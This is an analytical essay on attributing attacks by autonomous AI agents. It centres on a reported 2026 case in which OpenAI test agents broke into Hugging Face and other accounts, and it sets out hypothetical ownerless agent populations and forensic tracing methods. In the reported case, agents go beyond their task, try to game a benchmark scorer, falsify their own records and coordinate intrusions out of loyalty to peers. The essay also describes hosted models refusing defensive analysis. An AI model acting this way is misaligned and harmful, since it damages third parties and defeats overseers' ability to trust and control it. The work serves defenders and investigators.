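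Neither company could easily have traced the break-in alone. Hugging Face had OpenAI's network name in its records, but the agents had gone through several other people's machines, so OpenAI could have been another victim. OpenAI knew that its agents had collected Hugging Face credentials, but not that anyone had used them in this break-in. Linking the two sets of evidence depended on contact between companies that were on good terms and willing to share what they had.

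OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its statements about the campaign's length and the datasets, and on 30 July corrected those about third parties. The version of the public account that Schneier quotes from early August makes clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test. Readers could easily have blamed them because their benchmark's name appeared throughout the evidence.

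### Stealing the answers or studying the examiner

Once everyone knew whose agents they were, it was natural to assume that they had wanted the test answers. Hugging Face reached this conclusion after reconstructing about 17,600 actions, starting with the agents' preparations on other people's machines on 9 July. It had recovered many of the agents' logs from an outside server they used as a base. In its account, as Schneier quotes it, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions and broke in to steal them.

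Wijk and colleagues examined the same events from the inside and found a stranger motive. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the flags were generated and could produce one for any task, so they did not need to steal answers.

The agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each attempt and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They wanted to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, which might be on Hugging Face, would give them clues about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how to fool the scorer seems to have been a more important motive than finding solutions.

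The intrusion seems to have been an attempt to get round a scoring check that probably did not exist. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Investigators at Hugging Face could not have worked this out from even the best server logs, because the explanation depended on the agents' false assumption about a test that another company was running.

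The files the agents took do not help much in choosing between the two motives, because an agent looking for answers and one looking for information about the scorer would both seek datasets connected with ExploitGym. The agreement between Hugging Face and OpenAI also adds little, because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that the models were after test solutions and then contributed to Hugging Face's account.

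OpenAI kept to that explanation in its August report, which describes the models as trying to find or steal the solution, even though the other view was based on OpenAI's own transcripts. Both accounts describe cheating, and the hundreds of agents may not all have had the same goal. On 8 July, some did ask on the message board for public material about the tests. But Wijk and colleagues have better evidence for what drove the attack as a whole, because they could read the agents' reasons for choosing Hugging Face.

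Whether there was an operator depends little on which account is right, because nobody was going to profit from a better score. But the difference would matter to a defender. Agents looking for an answer file may leave once they have it, while agents trying to learn how someone else's scoring system works may keep searching logs and private code for as long as they can.

### How the outside researchers worked

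Investigators rarely get to read an intruder's reasoning, and the findings on motive depend on the access they were given. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, focusing on activity from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It also supplied about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files.

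To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They estimate they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

Three people could not read all this in six days, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They tried to check its work by hand but often had to trust it.

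Their independence also had limits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, ran the searches that produced the transcripts and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. It did not pay them but provided computing credits, of which they used about $400,000. They say that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but that they stand by their conclusions.

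In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent falsified the record of what it was doing. All the examples the researchers found were small experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. They also did not seem to be trying to alter their chains of thought, so the evidence about their motives may be more reliable than the record of their commands.

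### Orders from another agent

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who had captured these messages without knowing their source would have had good reason to think they came from a large criminal organisation.

One agent acted as a manager. It called itself PHASEONE followed by a second word, which OpenAI removed from the published report. Wijk and colleagues found that it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents and posted about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Agents used words such as "HOLD",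 "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with one another.

An analyst could correctly infer an organisation from all this, since the members divided the labour and some followed instructions from others. But it would be a mistake to assume that the members were people, or that a person had put the manager in charge.

The agents' reasons for joining would also have been hard to guess. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack soon joined in. Their chains of thought show that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful to many agents, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to the improvised board.

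Hugging Face wrote that the agent followed a standard pattern once it was inside, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attack's speed and autonomy were new. So an analyst who compared the attack's methods with those of known groups might well have found a match, without learning that nobody had ordered the attack.

OpenAI concludes from the case that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations "require continuous human direction". An operation can still have a human operator who does not direct it continuously, and OpenAI predicts that human attackers will adopt groups of agents like these. Its report therefore gives defenders much less reason to stop looking for a person who wanted the attack than to stop looking for one controlling it in real time.

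### Other victims, other messengers

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that during this attack its agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly. Any account holder who checked the login records would have seen a sign-in with a valid password, and would naturally have suspected a human thief.

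The breaches during Anthropic's security tests also became public because the deployer disclosed them. An investigator on the victim's side would have found a deliberate intrusion into a real network and could hardly have guessed that the intruder's instructions described the network as a simulation. With Anthropic's records, the same actions look more like a misdirected exercise than attempted theft. Google has also disclosed breaches.

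A US government case took longer to come to light. On 18 June OpenAI's agents accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans, and the notification came 12 weeks later, on 10 September. The access happened during the busiest week on the wiki message boards, so the two may be connected, though the timing does not prove it.

Whether the Medicare access was a hack is disputed, and the answer should depend on what the agents had to get past. Operators of statistics sites expect automated visitors, and a program that collects figures clumsily or excessively is a nuisance. If an agent gets around a restriction to reach the same figures, "hack" is easier to defend, even if the figures were harmless. Neither label would show whether anybody had ordered the access. An investigator who called it a hack might still be too quick to look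 for someone who wanted to defraud Medicare, and one who called it a nuisance might never ask whose agents they were.

Hugging Face did better than most victims could expect to. It detected the intruder itself, identified it as an agent and recovered much of its activity. The hosted models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It still needed OpenAI to find out where the agents had come from.

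### What the deployer's records made possible

OpenAI could explain the attack from the transcripts it had kept, and it could end the attack because the agents ran on its own machines. On 20 July its responders disabled 311 message-board folders, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. They then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after the first of these measures, even though OpenAI had full control of its computers.

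If a population of agents had no owner, nobody would hold a central set of transcripts or call a victim to compare stolen passwords. Some evidence might still be available on captured machines. Hugging Face recovered its logs from a server that the agents had taken over, without needing OpenAI's files. An investigator who found a working copy of an ownerless agent might also find its prompt and notes, which could explain what the copy was trying to do but would not show that no one else was involved.

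The cases of 2026 are therefore a poor model for how investigators would discover an ownerless population. Outsiders first recognised the agents on the wikis, but the company that had deployed them had to confirm whose they were. In the Hugging Face case, the company did so because an alert went off in time. The known cases are also limited to those in which the deployer noticed something, or other people noticed and the deployer admitted it. There may be others in which a company has not checked its records, or has checked them and said nothing.

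If no AI company has claimed an unexplained agent a month after it attacks a network, that is weak evidence that the agent had no deployer, because the Medicare notification took almost three months.

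## How an ownerless population could be filed as a crime or a state campaign

Five days after Hugging Face reported an unidentified intruder using AI agents, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. If the agents had no owner, nobody could have claimed them, and Hugging Face's records would probably still describe an unknown attacker with AI agents. The police or an intelligence agency might by now have settled on a suspect.

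Five premises lead from a first report to a mistake of that kind:

1. The first reports of an attack enter systems in which nearly every category of attacker is human.
2. An ownerless population would leave traces that fit those categories.
3. Investigators interpret later evidence in the light of the first label.
4. The label determines the response.
5. Responses aimed at a person do not stop the copies.

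If all five hold, investigators could record an ownerless population as a crime or a state campaign and act against somebody while the copies keep spreading.

Nobody has publicly confirmed an ownerless population, so the argument is about what could happen. Even if each of its five premises had an independent 80 percent chance of holding in a given case, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But the argument does not need them all to hold in most cases, because a single population that investigators failed to recognise could do a great deal of damage.

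### From the first report to a label

An analyst can usually enter "unknown" or "other" on the forms and explain the case in the notes. But even if the notes describe an autonomous agent, as Hugging Face's first statement did, a police officer who reads them will still ask whose agent it was.

Some official classifications have no "unknown" category. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a 2026 US presidential memorandum that creates a programme in which private companies, under government control, spy on and disrupt foreign cybercrime groups. A foreign group qualifies as a target unless it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. If intelligence agencies can't show a clear link to a government, officials are to assume that companies may act against the group. An ownerless population would have no such link, so officials who mistook it for a group would treat it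 as a criminal one. The companies would then be attacking servers that belong to the population's victims.

An agent leaves distinctive traces, and Hugging Face recognised one within days. But finding an agent doesn't rule out a human operator, because criminals and governments use agents too. Just Security mentions a month-long operation in which attackers used Claude against several Mexican government agencies. It also mentions a 2026 attack on Taiwan, with China-linked suspects, in which the Israeli company Dream believes AI agents took part. As such cases accumulate, an investigator who finds an agent has more reason to expect a person behind it. Many victims wouldn't recognise an agent at all, because they see only something like the website and emails for a holiday flat that doesn't exist.

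Analysts also change their minds, so a first label doesn't always last. Hugging Face and Check Point both corrected their first accounts, and companies that track clusters under neutral names expect to rename them. But both corrections depended on unusual sources. Hugging Face's relied on OpenAI's own records, and Check Point's relied on a directory that VoidLink's developer had left open.

Without such a source, an investigator can fit most new facts to the existing label. They can assume that the gang is patient if nobody demands a ransom, or that the suspect had accomplices if the attacks continue after an arrest. Both explanations are often correct, but an investigator who accepts them may fail to count these facts as slight evidence against the label.

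### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A label matters only if people act on it, and governments often respond cautiously. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. The United States blamed Russia and in 2020 charged six Russian military intelligence officers, but it did not go to war. Politics and the quality of the evidence affect how severe a response is, but the label still determines who receives it.

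RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how officials might choose a response to an attack before they know who carried it out. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and critical infrastructure such as power and water has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they are not communicating with anyone.

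The participants wanted very different responses for different culprits:

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move forces to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

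The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. Participants in all four runs therefore wanted better ways to attribute AI attacks quickly and to tell accidents from intentional attacks. They also wanted a back channel to China ready before a crisis. When they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action.

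These findings support the claim that the label determines at least the general direction of the response. They are weaker evidence on whether officials would choose the wrong label, because the organisers revealed the right one halfway through. The participants had considered a rogue agent before then, which suggests that senior people can think of the possibility. However, they were taking part in a series of exercises about advanced AI, so the idea would have come to mind more easily than in an ordinary week. By RAND's count, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places, and current or former government officials filled 17.

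### Arrests and copies

An arrest can damage a criminal operation because police may seize its servers, freeze its accounts and find a password that lets them shut everything down. Some malware has a "kill switch", a built-in way to disable it, and someone used one to shut down the Mozi botnet. If a criminal launched an agent and lost control of it, finding that person might still give police a way to stop the copies, or at least the original prompt and software.

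But by definition nobody can recall an ownerless population, so the arrest would yield information at best. Seizing servers would remove only the copies on them. Suppose police remove 900 of 1,000 copies, and the remaining 100 double every five days, a rate in line with the "days" that Zhou and Freeman expected for a slow replicator. The population would return to 1,000 in about 17 days if nothing else slowed it. By then, police who believed they had broken up a gang might have stopped looking.

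Deterrence would fail more completely. A prison sentence may discourage other fraudsters, and sanctions may persuade a government to rein in its hackers. Neither gives a copy of an agent any reason to stop, unless its goal makes it care about prison or sanctions.

### A hypothetical series of frauds

Suppose 40 copies of an agent pay for their servers by committing small frauds in 12 countries. Some advertise holiday flats that don't exist, and others send false invoices to small businesses. Over six months, 600 victims lose an average of $150 each, or $90,000 in total. Most complain to their bank. About a hundred also go to the police, who open separate cases in dozens of towns.

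One police force traces $9,000 to the account of a money mule who thought she was processing payments for a travel company. She later began to suspect otherwise but carried on, and she pleads guilty. The police look for her employer, find false names and rented servers, and after a few months decide they have no more leads. They close the file and count the case as solved, while the copies, having lost one bank account, recruit somebody else.

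Splitting up the evidence can leave investigators with the wrong answer even if they all reason correctly. Suppose a detective starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a gang, and each of ten case files contains one independent clue that is twice as probable if nobody is behind the frauds. A detective who sees one file should move to odds of 99 to 2 and remain 98 percent sure that there is a gang. Someone with all ten files would double the odds of an ownerless population ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, and conclude that it was about ten times as likely as a gang. Clues this independent would be hard to find.

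Banks and fraud agencies connect cases, usually through shared accounts, telephone numbers or wording. They might well connect frauds committed by an ownerless population of agents, because an agent could easily vary its wording but would have more trouble finding a new bank account for every fraud. The likely result would be one large file on an international fraud ring, which would be more accurate than a hundred small ones but would still assume a human ringleader.

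### What a criminal charge requires

Police have a good legal reason to concentrate on the mule, because a computer-crime charge needs a person with a guilty state of mind. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Alston & Bird, explains that under the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally.

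If a user tells an agent to break into a bank, the user's intent satisfies the law's intent requirement. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking abilities, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable. It may also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. Prosecution would be hardest if neither the developer nor the user intended or could have expected what the agent did. Even then, evidence that somebody had ignored earlier warnings or switched off safety controls could change the result. As of July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case under the statute about hacking that an agent did on its own.

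Robert Morris argued that his worm had done more damage than he intended, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter computers without authorisation. A company running a lawful test may not have intended any unauthorised entry.

Prosecutors can't charge the copies in an ownerless population, so the defendant would have to be someone who helped start it or worked for it, such as a mule. If the person who launched the first copy is dead or impossible to identify, the police are left with an unsolved crime. The June 2026 executive order that Alston & Bird describe directs the US Department of Justice to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled intrusions, but it creates no new offence, so it won't change this.

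### A hypothetical spying campaign

Suppose instead that the copies are looking for powerful GPUs. In one country they break into two universities, a chip designer and a defence laboratory, using a public hacking tool that a rival government's known spying group also favours. The first security company to investigate notices the overlap and names the group with moderate confidence. A second company finds the same tool at another victim, cites the first report and names the group with high confidence. Officials now have two reports that rely on the same weak evidence, the use of a public tool.

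The government publicly blames its rival and imposes sanctions. The rival denies involvement, but a guilty state would do the same. Universities in the rival country then report similar intrusions, which should raise doubts, but analysts suspect a cover story. When the break-ins continue, officials decide that the sanctions were too weak and order military hackers to disable some of the rival's servers. The rival, which had no part in the original break-ins, retaliates by hacking the first country's networks. Anyone who investigates those networks will now find evidence of the rival's hackers, which seems to confirm the original accusation.

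Real governments have ways to avoid this. They may have informants or intercepted messages, and a message in which the rival's officials ask one another who is responsible would be excellent evidence of innocence. Governments have also tolerated decades of online spying and sabotage without going to war. Sanctions against the wrong government are therefore more likely than a military exchange, and either would require officials to act on thin evidence.

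The accusation might also be partly right. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that governments have an incentive to deploy autonomous cyber weapons before fully testing them. They suggest that a small country might want a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate by itself if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. They point out that a runaway drone eventually needs fuel and ammunition, while software can copy itself. In June 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind. If such a weapon escaped, investigators could correctly name the country that built it, but sanctions meant to make that government call off the attack would fail because it could no longer stop the weapon.

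Just Security highlights work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could run operations as sophisticated as those of major criminal groups and perhaps intelligence agencies. The institute's researchers identify three ways to lose control of them: the agents may depart from their operators' intentions, an adversary may take them over, or several agents may interact unexpectedly. In the researchers' fictional scenario, a US intelligence agency loses such an agent during a test. Months later, Western analysts blame the Chinese military for attacks on cloud companies, until Chinese analysts report that the same intruder is attacking firms in China.

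The researchers do not expect this from the first agents of this type, which would probably struggle to pay for their own computing power. They also doubt that cyberattacks will often lead governments to choose war. They are more concerned about an intrusion into military networks that also serve nuclear forces. A government that discovered one during a crisis might mistake it for preparation for a first strike, with only minutes to decide. An ownerless population looking for computing power would have no reason to know which networks to avoid. I think this danger is remote, but a wrong label would do the most harm here because there would be so little time to correct it.

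### State responsibility

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services. It is also responsible for a private group's conduct if the state instructed the group, or directed or controlled that conduct. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in the 1986 Nicaragua case, ruling that financing and equipping a group and helping to select its targets was not enough.

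Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that autonomous agents do not change these rules, because neither depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. If a military cyber command deploys an agent, the state is responsible for what the agent does. They think autonomy is more of a problem for individual responsibility.

Their reasoning is persuasive for an agent that a government has deployed, but it doesn't apply to copies that escaped from a private company. Those copies don't belong to a government or follow one's instructions, so a victim has no state to attribute the attacks to. Copies that escaped from a military laboratory are a harder case. The treaty wording that Nayak and colleagues propose would make a state responsible for harm within the limits of what it had authorised, and an escaped population might act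 far outside those limits.

A state may have a duty to deal with copies running on its territory once it knows about them. Failing to do so is a lesser wrong than ordering an attack, and would justify a different response. If a government retaliates and was mistaken about who was responsible, its countermeasures may be unlawful.

### Splitting attribution into three levels

Malik and colleagues use a framework that separates three questions about an autonomous attack: whose system acted (technical attribution), who deployed it (operational attribution), and who commanded the deployment (command attribution). Answering one question doesn't settle the others. Separating them would help investigators avoid mistakes such as assuming that a company's managers wanted an attack because its agents carried it out.

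Malik and colleagues often leave levels unfilled. The first three rows of the table give their own assessments. The last two apply the framework's levels to cases that Malik and colleagues do not assess, and stretch it to cover a private company.

| Case | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
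| Volt Typhoon, a campaign against US infrastructure attributed to China | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, which set up the test | Nobody ordered the attack |
| An ownerless population | Copies of the same agent, under nobody's control | Whoever launched the first copy, if anyone can find out | Nobody |

The words in the first three rows all mean that outsiders lack evidence. Somebody authorised Stuxnet, for example, but no record of the decision is public. The framework has no separate entry for cases where investigators looked for a commander and have good reason to think there wasn't one.

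The definitions make it difficult to add such an entry. Malik and colleagues consider technical attribution satisfied when forensic evidence shows that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation. Operational attribution requires a record that identifies the unit or commander who activated the system. Command attribution requires a commander who knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use. An analyst can leave all three blank for an ownerless population, but a reader would take the blanks to mean that a state had concealed its involvement well.

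The proposal would still improve on a single box marked "attacker". It would be more useful here with a small change that let analysts choose, at each level, between "not yet known" and "probably nobody", and give their reasons. Malik and colleagues have a different aim, to let legislatures scrutinise the autonomous weapons their own governments use. They propose that a government notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising one. The notice would record who launched a weapon that later escaped, but it would not cover an agent that escaped from a company or a criminal.

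### If containment is the same whoever attacks

A defender might reasonably see little use in asking who is responsible, since someone has to block the intruder, replace stolen passwords and repair the weakness whether the intruder is a teenager, an army or a piece of software. SANS Internet Storm Center takes roughly this view of the Hugging Face case, arguing that the most useful lessons concern containment and forensics and have little to do with advanced AI. RAND's participants also identified measures they would take whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses.

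Defenders don't need to know who is responsible in the first hours of an incident, and they should not wait for attribution before removing an intruder and fixing the security hole. Many victims never need to know. A hospital that has taken both steps may be one of them. But several later decisions depend on whether anyone is in charge.

| Decision | If a person is directing the activity | If nobody is |
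|---|---|---|
| Whether to watch the intruder before removing it | Watching for a few weeks may reveal who the person is | The copies may multiply in the meantime |
| Whether to negotiate | The person may be able to call off the attack | No copy can promise that the others will stop |
| Whom to put pressure on | The operator, their paymaster or the government that shelters them | Companies and owners whose machines run the copies |
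| When to close the case | After an arrest and the loss of the servers | When repeated searches find no working copies |

Deciding whether to keep watching is the most awkward choice, because police and intelligence agencies have good reasons to leave a human intruder in place while they gather evidence. Defenders who aren't sure whether a person is running the activity could study one isolated copy and remove the rest. They might lose a chance to catch somebody, but they would limit the spread.

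### If a human organisation is always answerable

Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, objects to the idea of an attack with nobody behind it. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, he argues that whether an AI acted by itself does not affect who is responsible. In the Hugging Face case, he writes, an organisation built a capable system, tested it with fewer safeguards and failed to contain it, and should answer for all three.

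He is right about that case, and the principle is useful. If companies could avoid blame by pointing to their agents' independence, they would have less reason to control the agents. Legislators and judges seem to be moving in the same direction. According to Alston & Bird, a new California law generally prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding civil liability solely because it acted autonomously. In a lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent, a US court focused on the agent's continued use of Amazon customers' accounts after Amazon withdrew permission, and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit. The court's order against Perplexity is on hold during an appeal.

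Answerability determines who should pay and who deserves punishment, provided that investigators can find the organisation and it still exists. If several contributed, a court may have to divide the blame between the company that published the model, the person who launched the first copy and the businesses that left their servers unprotected. Defenders also need to know whether the organisation they have found can end the attack. If it still hosts the agents, a telephone call may be enough. If the copies have spread to other people's machines, a court can order the organisation to pay for the clean-up, but somebody will still have to find and remove them.

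## What evidence would overturn the presumption

Defenders need good reason to believe that nobody is in charge before they stop looking for a culprit and concentrate on removing copies. Most of the signs they would notice first in an ownerless population are weak evidence that it has no operator, because an agent whose operator had set its goal and gone silent would leave the same traces.

Evidence counts against the presence of an operator only to the extent that it is more probable without an operator than with one. The cases with an operator have to include those where the operator has sent no instructions since the start but still intends to collect the proceeds or could still recall the agent.

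Leaving out silent operators can make evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose investigators watch an agent for a month and see no commands reach it. They estimate that this would happen with 90 percent of ownerless agents but only 2 percent of agents whose operators are actively directing them, which gives a likelihood ratio of 45. But if a third of all operators are silent, and 90 percent of their agents would also receive no commands, investigators would see no commands in about 31 percent of cases with an operator, which lowers the ratio to about 3.

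### A worked example

No ownerless population has been confirmed, so the figures in this example are illustrative rather than measured. Suppose copies of an agent have been committing small frauds for a year. An investigator starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that they have no owner, meaning one ownerless population for every 10,000 similar campaigns with an operator, and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence.

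| Evidence | Probability if ownerless | Probability with an operator | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards (ownerless to operated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 10,000 |
| Investigators have found no operator after six months | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 to 7,000 |
| The activity is unchanged after a suspect's arrest | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 | About 1 to 1,470 |
| Seized machines hold the weights and show no outside instruction for 60 days | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | About 1 to 16 |
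| The copies have spent a year's income only on computing | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | About even |

The failed search hardly changes the odds, because investigators often fail to find operators who exist. The arrest is more informative, but the police may have the wrong person, or the suspect may have partners. The figure of 0.2 allows for both possibilities.

The evidence from the seized machines makes the most difference. The machines hold the model's weights, so the agent doesn't depend on a company that hosts the model. The investigator also assumes that only one in a hundred campaigns with an operator would go 60 days without instructions, but that may change. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that AI-powered malware could work inside a victim's network with little or no command and control. If criminals adopt such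 malware and one in ten campaigns with an operator goes 60 days without instructions, the same evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 90.

Together, the four items are almost 10,000 times as probable without an operator as with one, yet they only bring the odds to even. At that point, announcing that nobody is in charge would be as wrong as blaming a gang. One more independent item with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the probability that the population has no owner to about 95 percent.

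### Two clues with one explanation

Multiplying the ratios works only if each probability accounts for the evidence already counted. The last two items in the example probably break this rule. After the investigator finds 60 days without instructions, most operators who closely manage their agents are no longer plausible suspects. The remaining suspects are mostly silent operators, who might well let the agents reinvest their income for a year.

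The probability of seeing the spending pattern if there is an operator might then be 0.5 instead of 0.05. The pattern's likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 1.6, and the final odds that nobody is in charge would be about 1 to 10, or a 9 percent chance.

The starting odds matter just as much:

| Starting odds | Final odds if the last two items are independent | Final odds if a silent operator could explain both |
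|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | About 10 to 1 | About even |
| 1 to 10,000 | About even | About 1 to 10 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | About 1 to 100 | About 1 to 1,000 |

Two careful investigators could differ by a factor of a thousand in their starting odds that no human operator is involved, because they have no past cases to count. They should therefore publish their starting odds separately from their likelihood ratios, so that readers who disagree with one can still use the other. The starting odds should rise as models get better at copying themselves. Under Cromwell's rule they should never be zero, because no evidence could then raise them.

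News coverage is a poor reason to doubt that a human operator is behind an incident. In November 2026, disruptions at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase led to speculation about AI. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Fox News that a technology contact thought superintelligence might be responsible, although Mullin himself was 98 percent certain that the incidents weren't cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations pointed to a router installation at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan and a capacity problem at Microsoft. Investigators need evidence that an AI agent was involved before they ask whether anyone was operating it.

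### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement, and a poor example of a strong kind can be worth less than a good example of a weak one.

| Evidence | What it could show | How there could still be an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Seized machines from several places | The copies run on their own weights and receive no instructions | The operator is silent, or has a hidden way to regain control |
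| A report of lost weights that match the copies | A developer lost control of this model | A thief took the weights, or somebody took over the copies later |
| Developers' logs | Who started the agent and what they told it to do | The logs are incomplete, or somebody took control after the agent left the developer's machines |
| Payment records | The income goes only towards keeping the copies running | The operator is reinvesting, or is reselling the computing power |
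| Behaviour after an arrest or a cut channel | The copies do not depend on that suspect or that channel | The police have the wrong person, or there is a backup channel |
| The agents' own messages | What the agents were told, or have inferred | The agents are mistaken, or their operator told them to lie |

Seized machines are the first evidence to examine, because investigators can run the captured copies of the software in isolation and compare copies from different countries for signs of a shared instruction. One machine isn't enough, because an operator might send commands to only a few copies, which then pass them on to others.

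A report of lost weights would be most useful if the developer had written it before the attacks began. Investigators could compare the missing file with the one on the seized machines, and an exact match would establish where the model came from. But this works only for weights the developer had kept private, because anyone could have downloaded the same file if the copies run on an open-weight model.

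Developers' logs can reveal what outsiders could not infer. In July 2026, matching credentials connected OpenAI with the Hugging Face intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's transcripts to study why the agents had attacked. The logs would be less complete for a population of ownerless agents, because the developer stops recording an agent's reasoning once the agent runs on someone else's machine.

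### Tracing an agent to an account

Researchers have developed several ways to investigate an agent from outside. These methods can show that an agent acted, and sometimes which model it used or whose account paid for it, but none can show on its own that nobody directed the agent.

Chocron and colleagues designed their method for an agent that is already causing harm. An authority, such as a police force, places distinctive content, called a "canary", where the agent will read it, then asks the company that hosts the model to search its logs from around that time. If the company finds the canary, it also finds the customer's account. The simplest canary is an invented reference code in a message.

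A criminal could defeat this with a program that rewrites every message before the model receives it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries embedded in the meaning or style of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. The program could remove these only by removing information the agent needs for its task.

A caller's mood is too common to identify anyone, so the authority secretly chooses several properties and the company looks for sessions that contain enough of them. If each property occurs independently in a tenth of ordinary sessions, about 1 session in 117 would contain at least three of five chosen properties by chance, or about 86 false matches among 10,000 sessions. Requiring all five would reduce this to about one false match in every ten such searches, but the company would miss the right session if the rewriting removed even one property.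 A criminal who knew all 30 properties used in one of the experiments, but not which five the authority had chosen, would have to suppress 28 of them to be certain of avoiding a three-property match.

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on web pages and on a hacking agent that attempted 15 purpose-built security challenges. They report near-perfect detection with simple codes when the operator doesn't try to evade them, and say that the subtler canaries withstand rewriting. These are laboratory results, and the hacking agent ran on a small model with 9 billion parameters.

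A match would be strong evidence against an ownerless population, because the company hosting the model could cut the agent off. It wouldn't necessarily identify an operator, since the agent might be using a stolen account. Finding no match would mean much less, because neither an ownerless population running on copied weights nor a criminal running an open-weight model on a rented server would produce one.

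### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents there soon appeared to found a religion and declare their hostility to humanity, and it was hard to tell how much of this came from people prompting them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out from the timing of posts. The agents' software woke them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which makes the timing of its posts less regular.

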